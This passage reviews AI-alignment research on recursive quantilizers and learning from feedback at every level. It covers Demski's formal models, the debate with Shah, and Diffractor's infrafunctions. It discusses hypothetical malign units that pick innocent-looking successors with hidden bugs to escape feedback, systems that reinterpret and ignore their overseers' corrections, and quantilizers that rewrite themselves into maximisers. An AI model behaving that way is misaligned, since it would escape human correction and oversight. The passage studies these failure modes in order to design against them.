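The term comes from the theory of Markov chains, processes in which the next state depends only on the present one. Suppose that every year 10% of a country's city dwellers move to the countryside, and 20% of country dwellers move to the city. Once two thirds of the people live in the city, 6.7% of the population moves each way every year, so the shares stay the same. Demski's process is a tree instead of a chain, because each new unit depends on three earlier ones.

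Mathematicians have studied such processes for other reasons. Mamurov and Rozikov (2015), in *On cubic stochastic operators and processes*, give breeding a new sort of plant from three others as one example. With a finite number of possible units, their general formula also describes Demski's tree. Let xᵢ be the share of unit i in one round, and let P(i, j, k → l) be the probability that quantilizing with i, j and k returns l. The share of l in the next round is the sum, over every choice of i, j and k, of:

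P(i, j, k → l) × xᵢ × xⱼ × xₖ

Each term in a Markov chain contains only one share. Mamurov and Rozikov note that processes with three shares per term are much more complicated.

### Choosing a stationary distribution by its starting point

A stationary distribution isn't necessarily a good one. For example, a unit's safe distribution might contain only that unit. If a, b and c are all copies of it, the quantilizer can only pick that unit, so a distribution containing only copies of it is stationary, whether the unit writes good letters or disastrous ones. Demski expected "lots of crazy fixed points", so he needed a way to steer the system towards good ones.

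His solution is to identify each stationary distribution by a starting distribution that leads to it. Nobody knows what all the stationary distributions are, but any distribution over units can serve as a starting distribution. This covers every stationary distribution, because a process that starts in one stays there. To find where a starting distribution leads, the system draws the starting units from it and runs the tree for long enough.

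In a Markov chain, mixing the starting points mixes the results in the same proportions. Suppose there are two countries like the one above, with no migration between them. If 30% of the people start in the first country, 30% will always live there, and the final distribution is a 30:70 mix of the two countries' stationary distributions.

This fails for a tree, because its starting units are independent draws from the same distribution. Demski illustrates the problem with XOR, an operation that takes two bits and returns 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. Suppose that units are bits, and each round returns the XOR of two draws. If a share p of the bits are ones, the two draws differ when the first is 1 and the second is 0, or the other way round. Each has probability p(1 − p), so the new share of ones is:

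2p(1 − p)

| Starting share of ones | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.487 | 0.4997 | 0.5 |

All zeros and all ones both lead to 0. If results mixed as they do in a Markov chain, an even mix of zeros and ones would also lead to 0, but it stays at 0.5.

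A starting share of 0.3 moves quickly toward 0.5 because 1 − 2p′ = (1 − 2p)², where p is the current share and p′ is the next. The value of 1 − 2p measures how far the mix is from even, and each round squares it, so it falls from 0.4 to 0.16, 0.0256 and then 0.0007. Any starting share strictly between 0 and 1 therefore leads to 0.5. Jamilov and Ladra (2026), in *On a family of non-Volterra quadratic operators acting on a simplex*, state the same result for the share of zeros. Blath, Jamilov and Scheutzow (2013), in *(G, μ)-Quadratic Stochastic Operators*, prove similarly fast convergence for a family of such systems.

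Small differences in the starting distribution can therefore have large effects. If every starting bit is 1, the final share of ones is 0. If one bit in a thousand is 0 instead, the share is within 0.001 of 0.5 after twelve rounds.

The example also shows that the system needs a probability for each possible starting distribution, because a probability for each starting unit is not enough to represent its uncertainty. Suppose it thinks the right starting distribution is equally likely to be all zeros or all ones. Both lead to 0, so it should be certain that the final bit is 0. If it averaged the two into a single distribution, half zeros and half ones, it would conclude that the final bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

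### Does the process settle down?

Demski acknowledged that running the tree might not lead to a stationary distribution. He suggested that limiting the size of the programs, or some other method, would solve this formally.

A size limit guarantees that a stationary distribution exists, because it leaves only finitely many possible units. Blath and colleagues point out that at least one stationary distribution always exists when there are finitely many types and two draws per round. This follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, and the same argument works for three draws.

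But the process may never reach it. The mathematician Stanisław Ulam conjectured that in systems with two draws per round, the shares would at least settle when averaged over time. In 1977 Zakharevich found a counterexample with three types. It works like a population playing rock-paper-scissors, where two players meet and the next generation gets a copy of the winner.

Quantilizers can reproduce this game exactly. Suppose there are three units, rock, paper and scissors, each with q = 1/2. Each unit's safe distribution is an even mix of itself and the unit that beats it. Its value function ranks that unit itself first, the unit that beats it second, and the unit it beats last. If rock supplies the value function and paper supplies the safe distribution, the candidates are paper and scissors. Rock's value function ranks paper higher, and paper also wins the game between rock and paper. The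 other combinations work the same way. So a tree of quantilizers can keep changing forever even with only three possible units, and a limit on program size does not prevent this.

The designers could stop after a fixed number of rounds, but in a case like this, one more round would change the result.

### Turning feedback into updates

If the process does settle, Demski can say what learning means: evidence against a unit counts as evidence against the starting distributions that produce it. He does not give a formula for this. Jérémy complained that the proposal never defines "feedback" or "process", and thought the idea of learning needed a lot of clarification before anyone added layers of feedback to it.

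One simple rule shows how the definition could work. For each piece of feedback, the system finds the share of units in each final distribution that have the fault the person pointed out. It multiplies the probability of each starting distribution by the share without the fault, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

Suppose the letter-writing assistant is considering two starting distributions, Mix 1 and Mix 2, and initially thinks they are equally likely. Its owner then gives feedback at three levels:

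| Level | What the owner says | Faulty units | Faulty share from Mix 1 | Faulty share from Mix 2 | Probability of Mix 1 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | "This letter is bad" | Those that output this letter | 40% | 10% | 0.40 |
| Value function | "An honest letter is better than a flattering one" | Those whose value function scores the flattering letter higher | 50% | 20% | 0.29 |
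| Judging safe distributions | "A distribution that includes forged letters isn't safe" | Those whose value function gives a high score to a unit with such a distribution | 70% | 40% | 0.17 |

After the first remark, Mix 1 has 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 and Mix 2 has 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, so the probability of Mix 1 is 0.30/0.75 = 0.40. The other two rows continue the calculation from 0.40.

The third remark is about how to judge safe distributions, so the system checks how each unit's value function scores the safe distributions of other units. Such an update changes every round, because it changes the distribution from which the whole tree grows. Demski says it is easiest to understand as a change to the second-to-last round, which picks the safe distribution for the last one.

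The same method covers many other kinds of feedback. If the designers want a safe distribution that resembles human behaviour, they can record what people do and favour units whose safe distributions fit the records. They can also give evidence about how to score value functions, or about which distributions over safe distributions are safe. For process-level feedback, they can give value functions access to the source code of other units and train these functions to give very low scores to units with suspicious code. Demski suggests it would be "fascinating" to have all these types of learning in one system.

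The procedure would require an enormous amount of computation. To find the shares in the table, the system would have to grow a large tree from each starting distribution, assume that it had converged, and repeat the run many times. A single run with ten rounds takes 29,524 quantilizations, so a thousand runs take about 30 million for each starting distribution. Demski knew of no way to make an update with less computation.

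### How the model scores on the nine criteria

Demski assessed the model against his own list:

| Criterion | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No perfect feedback | Not directly addressed | Coping with imperfect loss functions might help indirectly |
| Uncertain feedback | Missing | Easy to add |
| Reinterpretable feedback | A big failing | The system cannot revise how feedback becomes an update |
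| No perfect loss function | Very significantly addressed | Quantilizers optimise only mildly |
| Learning at all levels | Very significantly addressed | Quantilizers select the inputs of other quantilizers |
| Between-level sharing | Significantly addressed | One distribution over units serves every level, though Demski did not explain the sharing in detail |
| Process-level feedback | Significantly addressed | People can comment on any computation in the tree |
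| Whole-process feedback | Somewhat addressed | The starting distribution may be out of reach |
| Learned generalisation of process feedback | Significantly addressed | Evidence against a unit also counts against units that favoured it |

The last row improves on the Bayesian learner, where deleting a program makes a suspect neighbouring program more probable. If a person finds a malign unit in the final distribution, the starting distributions that lead to it lose probability. Those distributions tend to contain units that give the malign unit high scores, so these units become less likely too.

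People could also give the system general advice on how value functions should judge units. Demski thought this might generalise further, but he wasn't sure. He wanted a theorem on whether the two kinds of feedback are equivalent.

### Feedback with a fixed meaning

Demski thought the model's most serious problem was that it cannot reinterpret feedback. Someone has to decide how each piece of feedback changes the probabilities of units, and that decision is permanent.

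Suppose the designers decide that the label "bad" counts against every unit that outputs the labeled letter. The units then learn, from other evidence, that the owner labels letters at random just before lunch. They can use this to interpret data they receive as input, such as an archive of her emails. But her labels don't reach them as input. The designers' rule uses the labels to change the units' probabilities from outside, so a label she gave just before lunch keeps its full effect.

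The same problem affects feedback about values. A unit may become much better at inferring what people value from what they say, but this does not directly change how the system responds when someone gives it evidence about the value function. Demski concluded that the system's ability to learn how to learn was "somewhat limited/shallow". The designers would still have to trust their own rule for translating feedback into updates, which is the kind of trust he had set out to avoid.

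### Malign units that disappear

Demski had hoped that a stationary distribution would merge all the levels into one, so that every part of the system could be corrected. He then noticed a problem with the units at the top of the tree, which come straight from the starting distribution. If most of them are malign, they can select successors that look innocent but contain subtle, harmful bugs, after which the original malign code disappears.

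A case with two units shows why feedback then fails. Unit M has openly malign code, and unit H looks harmless but has a hidden bug. The safe distribution for each unit contains only H. If every starting unit is M, the first round and every later round return only H, so the final distribution contains no copies of M.

Now suppose someone reads M's code and reports that M is malign. Under the rule used for the letter-writing assistant, the system checks M's share of the final distribution, which is 0. It therefore multiplies the probability of this starting distribution by 1, so the report has no effect.

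People could instead give feedback directly on the starting distribution and mark down any distribution that contains M. But this feedback would not generalise. Evidence against a unit lower in the tree also counts against whatever selected it, whereas nothing selected the units at the top. If another unit, N, has different malign code and also selects H, people would have to find and report N separately.

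Demski described the dilemma again the next month in *Recursive Quantilizers II*. In the first model, starting distributions are judged "only on their later consequences", which leaves them open to malign reasoning. If people could give direct feedback on these distributions, they would have access to the whole process, but the system would not learn to generalise from that feedback. The model can therefore meet either criterion at the top of the tree, but not both.

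### A repair that nobody knew how to carry out

The only solution Demski saw was to drop the separate starting distributions and have the system assign probabilities directly to stationary distributions. This amounts to assuming that the starting distribution is already stationary, so units at every level of the tree, including the top, have the same distribution.

A malign unit could then no longer act once and vanish. A distribution containing only M would not qualify, because it turns into H after one round. If a stationary distribution contains M, some of its units must keep selecting M, and feedback against M would count against them too.

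The repair would let people give feedback on every unit, but it would not make harmful units such as H easier to recognise. A distribution made up entirely of H is stationary, so the system could still consider it, and people would have to find the bug in H's code.

Demski himself objected that the repair is "annoyingly non-constructive": it specifies what the system should use without giving a way to find it. In the XOR example, solving p = 2p(1 − p) gives the stationary shares, 0 and 0.5. No such shortcut is known for distributions over programs. The obvious method, choosing a starting distribution and running the tree until it settles, requires running code that may be malign, which the repair was supposed to avoid.

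Running the process can also miss stationary distributions. In the XOR example, a share of 0 is stationary, but the process reaches it only if it starts at exactly 0 or 1. If it starts at 0.001, it goes to 0.5. In January 2026, Jamilov and Ladra described the general problem of working out where such processes end up as still open even for much simpler systems, with two draws per round and only three types.

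### Does a fixed point help?

Charlie Steiner raised a more basic doubt in a comment on *Learning Normativity*. He thought the units were a clever way to see what designers could adjust, but he wasn't sure a fixed point would be much use unless the starting point was already benign "in a quite strong sense".

Steiner had considered a similar series of levels in *Gricean communication and meta-preferences* (2020). To find out what someone values, a machine needs a model of her, and it should presumably use the model she would think best. But to find out which model that is, it needs a model of her preferences about models, and so on. Steiner considered two ways to deal with this. One is to look for a fixed point, a model of her preferences under which she would prefer that same model. The other is to stop after a few levels, as people do when they communicate. When a driver flashes her headlights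 to tell another driver to check his, she expects him to work out why. He may also consider what she expected him to think, but neither needs to go much further.

Steiner preferred the second approach, partly because people are inconsistent and cannot hold a complete model of themselves in their heads. He worried that anything able to approve of whole models of human preferences would no longer be thinking much like a human. He admitted that the comparison with communication was imperfect, because each deeper level of a conversation is a simpler part of the one before, whereas preferences about preferences seem to become more complicated at every step.

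Demski agreed that designers should be very sceptical of an arbitrary fixed point. He wanted a system's consistency to come from sufficiently humanlike deliberation. He compared the danger to a problem with an idea of Paul Christiano's, in which a person answers questions with the help of copies of herself, who can consult further copies. If the copies can keep consulting each other forever, their answers might be consistent but malign. Designers can avoid this by giving each question a limited budget for further consultation, or by stopping the process at random.

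Demski still wanted to use fixed points, because they merge all the levels into one. He distinguished the standards of rationality built into the design from those the system would learn. The design could require an exact fixed point while the system gradually improved on simple early ideas, since the fixed point is a stationary distribution that many successive rounds would also produce.

But nothing in the model ensures that each round improves on the last. M's successors are no better than M, and a unit that selects only itself never changes. Demski admitted that the model probably did not capture enough of this careful, step-by-step improvement. He had already accepted the need for a benign starting point, so he and Steiner disagreed less about the danger than about whether fixed points were worth pursuing despite it.

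## December 2020: the second formal model and the case against quantilizers

The first model had two serious faults. It fixed the meaning of feedback permanently, and malign units at the top of the tree could do damage and disappear before any feedback reached them. A month later, in *Recursive Quantilizers II*, Demski rebuilt the model so that people's feedback enters at the top of the tree. He thought this dealt with both faults, but by then he had begun to suspect that quantilizers were the wrong starting point.

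### Systems that answer questions

In the new model, quantilizers select question-answering systems. These do the same job as the earlier units, but they supply everything by answering questions. The owner of the letter-writing assistant could ask one what to write to her landlord. A quantilizer could query it about how good another question-answering system is, which gives a value function, or about which systems would be safe to choose from, which gives a safe distribution.

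People provide the first safe distribution over these systems and the first value function for scoring them, and the first round quantilizes with both. Each later round draws two systems independently from the previous round's results, takes the value function from one and the safe distribution from the other, and quantilizes again. The rounds continue until another would change nothing. Demski describes this as an ideal, so he allows it unlimited computing power. He leaves open whether the designers fix q or get it from a third system, and offers no new suggestion for estimating it.

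With q fixed, each round needs two inputs instead of three, so computing one result after ten rounds takes 1,023 quantilizations instead of 29,524. But the process can still fail to settle, as in the rock-paper-scissors example, which already used only two inputs per round and a fixed q of 1/2.

Each system in the tree is evaluated by a different system on a separate branch, which may detect mistakes that self-evaluation would miss. But the branches are not fully independent, because they all start from the same safe distribution and value function, and a fault in either could appear in every branch.

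### What people put into the first round

The first value function can be crude. It might convert people's explicit labels into a score and ignore their comments and the context. Demski saw no need to build in even a simple understanding of language, since the question-answering systems are supposed to learn that from the labels. The function should accept uncertain labels, for example as virtual evidence.

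He imagined three kinds of training data:

- a large number of human answers to questions, which would give the first systems most of their knowledge of the world
- question-answering systems that people have inspected and labelled "ok" or "bad", including toy examples built to show bad behaviour
- records of systems at work, in which people have marked particular steps as bad

The systems learn to imitate these judgements when they evaluate each other, which is how feedback on one system is meant to generalise. In the earlier example, a report that unit M was malign had no effect, because M had vanished by the last round. In the new model, the report goes into the data for the first round, where M gets a low score. Any system that rates M highly also gets a low score, since it disagrees with the people who inspected M. A system with different malign code loses points if it is lenient towards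 M or shares a fault that people have already labelled. This depends on people being able to judge such systems, and the alignment researcher Rohin Shah doubted that they could at high levels.

People write the first value function, and it doesn't change afterwards. This is compatible with whole-process feedback, which covers only the parts of a system that can adapt. But the designers still have to trust the first value function to favour systems that will improve on it.

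### Listening and reinterpreting

Demski added two criteria to his original list to clarify reinterpretable feedback. *Robust listening* means that the system never reaches a state where it entirely ignores people, so they can correct it if it goes off course. *Arbitrary reinterpretation* means that the system can completely change its view of what feedback means, using a detailed model of the people who gave it.

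These criteria conflict. Suppose the assistant has decided that its owner is too tired in the evening to judge letters, and one evening she tells it to stop ignoring her. If it can reinterpret any feedback, it can attribute this to tiredness too. Its designers could prevent that by making it take some kinds of feedback literally, but then it could not correct for mistakes in that feedback.

The new model is meant to satisfy both criteria by separating them into different rounds. All feedback goes into the first round, where it is taken literally. Later rounds use value functions from systems that, if all goes well, understand the feedback better.

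Suppose the owner has marked 100 letters as good or bad, and 20 marks are random because she made them just before lunch. The first value function counts how many marks a system matches. A system that has learned her taste will match the 80 careful marks and about 10 of the random ones, for a score of about 90. A system that has learned nothing about her taste will score about 50. So even a literal count favours the system that has learned her taste. If that system has also learned that her marks just before lunch are random, its value function can ignore those 20 marks in the second round. But a system that had memorised all 100 marks would score 100, so the literal round also does some harm that later rounds have to undo.

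People can use the first round to protect their influence on later rounds. They can mark down systems that dismiss objections, systems that fail to mark those systems down, and so on. Demski concludes that the final result depends completely on a literal reading of the feedback and is also completely the product of a more careful reading.

This gives people the kind of control a charity's founder has when she appoints the first trustees and they appoint their successors. Her choice affects everything that follows, but she must rely on each set of trustees to pass on her rule about listening to her. Similarly, if the systems selected in one round interpret the rule about listening to people too loosely, nothing in the next round requires a return to the literal version.

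### Quantilizing in place of a person

Much of the new model comes from Paul Christiano. HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is his idea of a person who answers questions by consulting copies of herself. She consults them through a machine that answers exactly as she would if she could consult the same machine.

Iterated amplification trains an AI system to approximate something like HCH. It alternates between two steps. In amplification, a person answers questions with help from the current model, which should let her answer harder questions than she could alone. In distillation, developers train a new model to give the same answers much faster. The new model then helps her in the next amplification step.

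Demski keeps distillation but uses a quantilizer for amplification:

1. Quantilize people's safe distribution using their value function. Call the resulting distribution over question-answering systems A₁.
2. Train a fast model to produce systems with roughly the same distribution as A₁. Call its distribution D₁.
3. Draw two systems from D₁. Take the value function from one and the safe distribution from the other, and quantilize to get A₂.
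4. Train a model on A₂ to get D₂, and continue in the same way.

Demski says this would converge to the ideal if distillation were perfect. It avoids regrowing the whole tree for every result, because each round needs only two draws from the latest model. But a quantilizer's safety guarantee applies to A₁, and D₁ only approximates A₁. If training makes a rare, dangerous system slightly more common, the next round starts with more risk than the guarantee allowed for.

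The choice between a person and a quantilizer affects what the system can become. In iterated amplification, a person decides at every stage how to use the model. Demski thinks this plausibly helps with alignment, but it may limit the system to problems people know how to break into parts. In his own model, people can point out faults in human reasoning, and the system tries to reason better. If people believe HCH is the ideal way to reason, the process should end up with something like HCH, and Demski would count it as a failure if it could not.

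Some people who heard the idea asked whether it could just be advice to the person in HCH. Demski thought not, because that person has to follow safety rules. One rule might forbid her to simulate an unrestricted search through a large space of hypotheses, and nobody has written down all the rules she would need. People must also be able to understand every step of a safe HCH, so it could not use the unfamiliar concepts that a language model might develop from reading vast amounts of text. Demski's question-answering systems might be able to use those concepts, because they would learn from such data directly.

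People might still have to forbid this if they could not check that the reasoning was safe. Demski replied that in that case, even after many rounds of improving people's standards for judging reasoning, no reasoning they approve of could endorse it, so no robustly aligned method could use it either. The argument works if the rounds reach everything people's standards would eventually allow. If the rounds stall early or settle on something bad, their failure is not evidence about other methods.

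### Feedback that arrives late

The ideal assumes that people give all their feedback before the first round. In practice, they would want to look at the systems that training produces and respond to what they find. Demski thought most of the data on how to judge systems might come from these interactions, so designers could not collect it all in advance.

This puts robust listening at what Demski calls "serious risk". Suppose the designers run five rounds using the owner's first 100 marks, and she then adds 10 more. Ideally, they would use all 110 in the first round. If they continue from the fifth round instead, the systems already trained will interpret the new marks. Those systems may rule out that she is right on the very matters where she most needs to correct them.

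The designers could start again with all 110 marks. Demski thought they would often do this early in training, but restarting requires more resources as training goes on. He saw a balance between the amount of feedback and the number of rounds. With very little feedback, more rounds produce nonsense, because the systems haven't learned enough to pursue anything coherent. With a moderate amount, the process may fail or move toward good results, but it also has a high risk of producing capable, malign systems. With enough feedback, it should reach good results however many rounds follow.

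So the designers should run few rounds until they have plenty of feedback. But nobody knows how to tell how many rounds a given amount of feedback will support. Demski hoped for an engineering solution, such as training the system to look for the result it would have reached if it had started with everything it knows now. The system would have to learn this early, before it could explain the instruction away.

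### How the risk grows

Demski's first objection to quantilizers is that their guarantee gets weaker with every round. If a safe distribution has a probability c of catastrophe, one round of quantilization raises this to at most c/q. In the simplest version of repeated quantilization, the result of each round becomes the safe distribution for the next. If nothing else improves, the second round starts with a risk of up to c/q and can divide it by q again. After n rounds:

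probability of catastrophe ≤ c/qⁿ

With c = 0.000001 and q = 0.1, the limit rises tenfold each time:

| Round | Highest possible risk |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001 |
| 2 | 0.0001 |
| 3 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 1 |

By the sixth round, the bound no longer rules anything out. If the value function stays the same, each round keeps the top tenth of what the previous round kept, so six rounds keep the top millionth of the original distribution. Catastrophic options made up a millionth of that distribution, so if the value function wrongly ranks them highest, only they remain.

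Demski's model is more complicated, because a selected system proposes the next safe distribution. It could propose a safer one, or one that is worse than anything the bound allows for. A commenter compared the problem to evolution, where organisms cannot change themselves arbitrarily within one generation, but little limits where they end up over many generations.

Demski could imagine a solution in which each round is overwhelmingly likely to improve the value functions and safe distributions for the next. The system would then get better at recognising catastrophes, and later rounds could actively avoid dangers that earlier ones could only hedge against. The risks would still accumulate across rounds, but the total could be very small.

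Suppose, for example, that each round adds half as much risk as the one before. If the first round adds r, the total after any number of rounds is less than:

r + r/2 + r/4 + r/8 + ... = 2r

With r = 0.00001, the total never reaches 0.00002. But this requires a large improvement every round. After one round with q = 0.1, the selected systems could have a risk as high as 10c. For the second round to add half as much risk as the first, the next safe distribution must have a risk of only c/2. The selected systems may therefore have to propose a distribution with a twentieth of their own risk.

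Demski saw no clear way to argue that the improvement would be large enough. The original guarantee holds for every value function, even a terrible one, so designers cannot use it to show that the selected systems are any better at recognising danger. To prove this, they would have to assume that the value function tends to rank safer systems higher, but they chose a quantilizer to avoid trusting the value function that much.

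### When a poor choice picks the next one

Quantilization also relies on random choices being usually harmless. A mediocre choice of letter just produces a mediocre letter, but a mediocre value function helps choose other systems, which supply value functions and safe distributions for later rounds. Demski calls the result value drift. He saw nothing in the basic design to correct it, because the output of a quantilization will be poor if either input is poor enough.

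A simple calculation shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose that every system is either sound or poor, and that a round produces a sound system only if both its inputs are sound. If a share s of the systems are sound in one round, the share in the next is s². Starting with one poor system in a thousand gives:

| Further rounds | Share of poor systems |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 3% |
| 10 | 64% |
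| 12 | 98% |

Now suppose that a sound input can sometimes make up for a poor one. If one sound and one poor input produce a poor system with probability r, and two inputs of the same kind always produce that kind, the share p of poor systems becomes:

p² + 2rp(1 − p)

When p is small, this is about 2rp, so poor systems die out if r is below 1/2 and spread if it is above 1/2. In this example, a sound system has to correct a poor partner more than half the time.

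Demski describes the conditions for a basin of attraction in similar terms. The safe distributions must always give good proposals a reasonable probability, and the value functions must always have good enough general principles to correct random errors. Each round must also produce something better than the last. The first safe distribution must put the system inside this basin with very high probability, so it is much harder to design than a distribution of harmless letters.

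### Too many coherent alternatives

Demski gives another reason to think a suitable safe distribution would be hard to find. The first round has to select a system that fits people's feedback very well, because small errors in its values could take later rounds in the wrong direction. Such systems are likely to be rare, so q has to be very small.

But many other value systems should be just as coherent as the intended one and have basins of attraction of similar size. They are dangerous because the process could settle into one and keep refining the wrong values. Unlike the rival explanations of behaviour that Armstrong and Mindermann described, they do not fit the feedback well.

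Suppose that one candidate system in a billion is close enough to the owner's values, and that there are 1,000 rival value systems, each as common as hers. For the quantilizer to select mainly systems with her values, q must be about one in a billion. The probability c of drawing one of the rivals from the safe distribution is 1,000 in a billion, so c/q, the guaranteed upper limit on the probability of selecting a rival, is 1,000. This limit rules nothing out, because no probability can exceed 1.

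A good value function would exclude the rivals by giving them low scores, but the guarantee doesn't assume that the value function is good. Designers who relied on it here would be trusting it under extremely strong optimisation, which quantilizers are supposed to avoid. The alternative is a safe distribution in which systems with the right values are already much more common than their rivals. Demski remarks that this distribution would be "doing a lot of work for us". Designers who could write it down would already have solved much of the alignment problem.

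### Starting again every round

Demski also thought recursive quantilization did not incorporate the lesson of radical probabilism, Richard Jeffrey's account of how a rational person changes her mind. Each round has to rebuild its whole picture of good reasoning from the principles developed in the previous round, and nothing guarantees that the result fits what the earlier systems expected.

Suppose a system from the fifth round is 60% confident that the owner would endorse a certain letter, but its sixth-round successor will predictably be only 40% confident. A bookmaker who trades with both can make a guaranteed profit, as he could from the owner when she expected to change her mind overnight. Demski saw no reason to expect recursive quantilization to avoid this or similar incoherence between rounds.

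Demski also objected that a quantilizer produces a single result, so he had to treat each question-answering system as a whole, when it might be better to combine many experts that each understand part of the world. He further objected that, because the design is built around optimisation, beliefs about the world have only a secondary role, which makes it hard to see how the system learns from new information.

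None of these objections proves that the approach is impossible. Demski said there was still some hope, but that recursive quantilization would need further ideas.

### Smaller steps and a rule for stopping

He suggested some of those ideas in the comments. The first was to begin with a working question-answering system and sample only systems close to it, instead of, say, random neural networks. Quantilizers would then start from an aligned system and only have to improve it. Designers would only need harmful changes to be rare among small changes to that system, instead of needing aligned systems to be more common than malign ones in general.

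A small change is difficult to define. Reversing the sign of a value function might alter very little code, so Demski thought it would be better to compare systems by their answers. Comparing answers makes nearby systems much harder to sample, and even a single changed answer can be disastrous later. For example, a system might keep its own value function but prefer successors with the opposite one.

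Designers could also compare the answers of the systems that each candidate would select, and of the systems those would select in turn. Checking each extra generation would make designers less likely to miss a hidden reversal, but it would also make sampling significantly harder. Demski asked at what point designers could be satisfied. This is another version of his original problem, since checking any fixed number of generations leaves the next one unchecked.

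Second, he suggested requiring every round to produce an improvement, and stopping the process if it cannot safely rule out the current system and all earlier ones. This is close to requiring q to be at most 1/2, but if only 2% of nearby systems are better than the current one, q has to be below 0.02. Demski considered requiring improvement in several respects at once, such as answers to example questions, the safety of the system's reasoning, and the quality of its value function and safe distribution. Each additional requirement would make the process more likely to stop early.

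Demski thought it especially important that the risk of catastrophe should fall, and suggested, as one possible rule, continuing only if the estimated risk halves each time. If the estimates were correct, the total risk would stay within the limit calculated above. But each round's estimate comes from earlier systems, so the first system needs a good model of how to judge catastrophic risk, and later ones have to preserve and improve it. Demski acknowledged that one bad estimate in the chain could itself be catastrophic.

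### A quantilizer that wants to stay one

Demski and Garrabrant had raised a different problem in 2019. A quantilizing agent has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or builds another agent. Suppose its value function scores three letters at 10, 9 and 8. Choosing at random gives an average of 9, and always choosing the best gives 10. The agent would therefore do better by its own value function if it rewrote itself as a maximiser.

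In 2023 the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor addressed this in *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization*. An infrafunction is, roughly, a set of possible utility functions. An agent that uses one scores each option, or random choice among options, by its expected value under the function in the set that rates it lowest. The agent may prefer a random choice to any single option because randomizing makes it less exposed to an error about one option.

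A particular set produces quantilization. Let D be the safe distribution, U the utility function that the agent has, and V the true one. The agent assumes only that the average size of the error, |U − V|, is at most ε for options drawn from D. As *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* shows, the worst-case value of choosing options with probabilities P is then:

average of U under P − ε × (the largest value of P(a)/D(a))

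Suppose ten letters are equally likely under D, their scores run from 1 to 10, and ε is 0.4. The errors can add up to 4 points across the ten letters, and in the worst case they all reduce the value of letters the agent might choose.

| Choose at random from | Average score | Largest expected loss | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best letter only | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| The top 2 | 9.5 | 2 | 7.5 |
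| The top 3 | 9 | 1.33 | 7.67 |
| The top 4 | 8.5 | 1 | 7.5 |
| All 10 | 5.5 | 0.4 | 5.1 |

The best strategy is to quantilize with q = 0.3. The agent has no reason to rewrite itself to send only the top letter, because its worst case would fall from 7.67 to 6. The example also shows how one could derive q from an assumption about the size of the errors, though someone would have to know that ε is 0.4.

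Diffractor credits the link between quantilization and this kind of uncertainty to Jessica Taylor and Vanessa Kosoy. The post generalises it by measuring the error in other ways, which produces a range of strategies between quantilizing and maximising. It also shows how the agent can update its infrafunction as it observes the world, and proves that the agent never expects to do better by rewriting itself to pursue something else. Awkwardly, the update depends on what the agent would have done if events had gone differently. An agent that guards against the worst case can pay less attention to a possible utility function that it would already serve well in other circumstances.

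This answers the objection that a quantilizer has no reason to remain one, if the bound on its errors is correct. One commenter argued that Diffractor had hidden most of the difficulty in that assumption. If the bound holds, a plan to build a dangerous successor must already be very unlikely under the safe distribution, so even an ordinary quantilizer would rarely choose it. In practice, the usual way to achieve a difficult goal may be to build another optimiser, which by default will not have the same safeguards. The commenter expected such plans to make up most of the highest-scoring options and saw no simple distribution over plans that would separate them from the rest. Another commenter wondered what would happen if the safe distribution included actions that stop the agent from being a quantilizer.

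Infrafunctions also do not answer Demski's objections to repeated quantilization. The bound relates one value function to one safe distribution, but his model replaces both in every round. Even if the average error were at most 0.4 in the first round, the theory would not guarantee that limit in the second, so the risk could still grow and values drift.

The agent also stays safe by assuming that its utility function is "unfixably corrupted". It has no beliefs about the errors in that function except their average size under the safe distribution. If the owner explained that she had marked some letters at random before lunch, the agent could not use the explanation to work out which of its scores were wrong.

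## 2021: the dispute over whether every level must be learned

By the end of 2020 Demski had found serious faults in both his models, but he still thought the criteria behind them were right. Rohin Shah questioned those criteria. Shah covered Demski's proposal in the Alignment Newsletter, his regular digest of research in the field (issue 133, 13 January 2021). He also posted his opinion as a comment on *Recursive Quantilizers II*, where he and Demski argued about it at length.

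Shah thought the criteria were stronger than they needed to be, because a method of interpreting feedback only has to be accurate enough to produce good outcomes. He thought "we're probably fine" if an AI system learned an adequate notion of being helpful, or of being corrigible (roughly, letting people correct it and helping them do so). He preferred a standard Demski had suggested for the second model, which was to do as well as the limits of human reasoning allow.

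Demski replied that he had partly meant learning at every level as a goal worth aiming for, whether or not it was necessary. He also thought it was necessary unless someone solved the problem at a fixed level. He argued that corrigibility is not such a solution, because it already involves many levels. A corrigible system has to be cautious about whether it is aligned and about whether it is cautious enough, and a definition at one level would leave out doubt about the definition itself.

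Shah accepted much of this. He wrote that any argument for a system's safety will probably rely on some property that the system keeps as it learns, modifies itself and builds successors, and that this property has to cover every level. But he was less convinced that producing such a system requires training with feedback at every level, and much of their disagreement is about this point.

### Feedback at the sixth level

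Shah's first objection was that people may not be able to give good feedback at high levels. When they think abstractly, they often miss considerations that would be obvious in a concrete case. The owner of the letter-writing assistant can see that a letter is cruel, but she may not think of cruelty when asked how a system should choose between ways of judging letters.

Demski agreed that this was a significant barrier, since people would have to provide a lot of information about a good number of levels. But he said that although the system had to be able to accept feedback at every level, it didn't have to receive any for most levels.

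Shah asked what use that ability would be if the feedback never came. If people could not give feedback at level 6 or above, would Demski be happy with a system that stopped at level 5? Shah guessed not, and could not see how that fitted with Demski's answer.

Demski said it would depend on why people failed. They might be unable to keep six levels in mind at once. A system that extrapolated from their behaviour could then copy their confusion, because that is the most obvious way to continue the pattern. He would want to teach the system to reason as if its feedback had come from people with better working memory, provided people agreed that a better memory would make them better reasoners. He compared this with Bayes' rule, which applies to any proposition, even though people only need to update on a fairly narrow range of them.

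He also suggested several ways for a lesson to reach levels on which nobody has commented:

- Some feedback applies everywhere. If people teach the system to distrust hypotheses with aims of their own, it should do so whether it is choosing letters or ways of judging them.
- What people do at one level is evidence about the next. If the owner always rereads a letter before judging it, she probably thinks that is a good way to judge letters. The system also has to learn when this inference fails, because people have habits they don't endorse.
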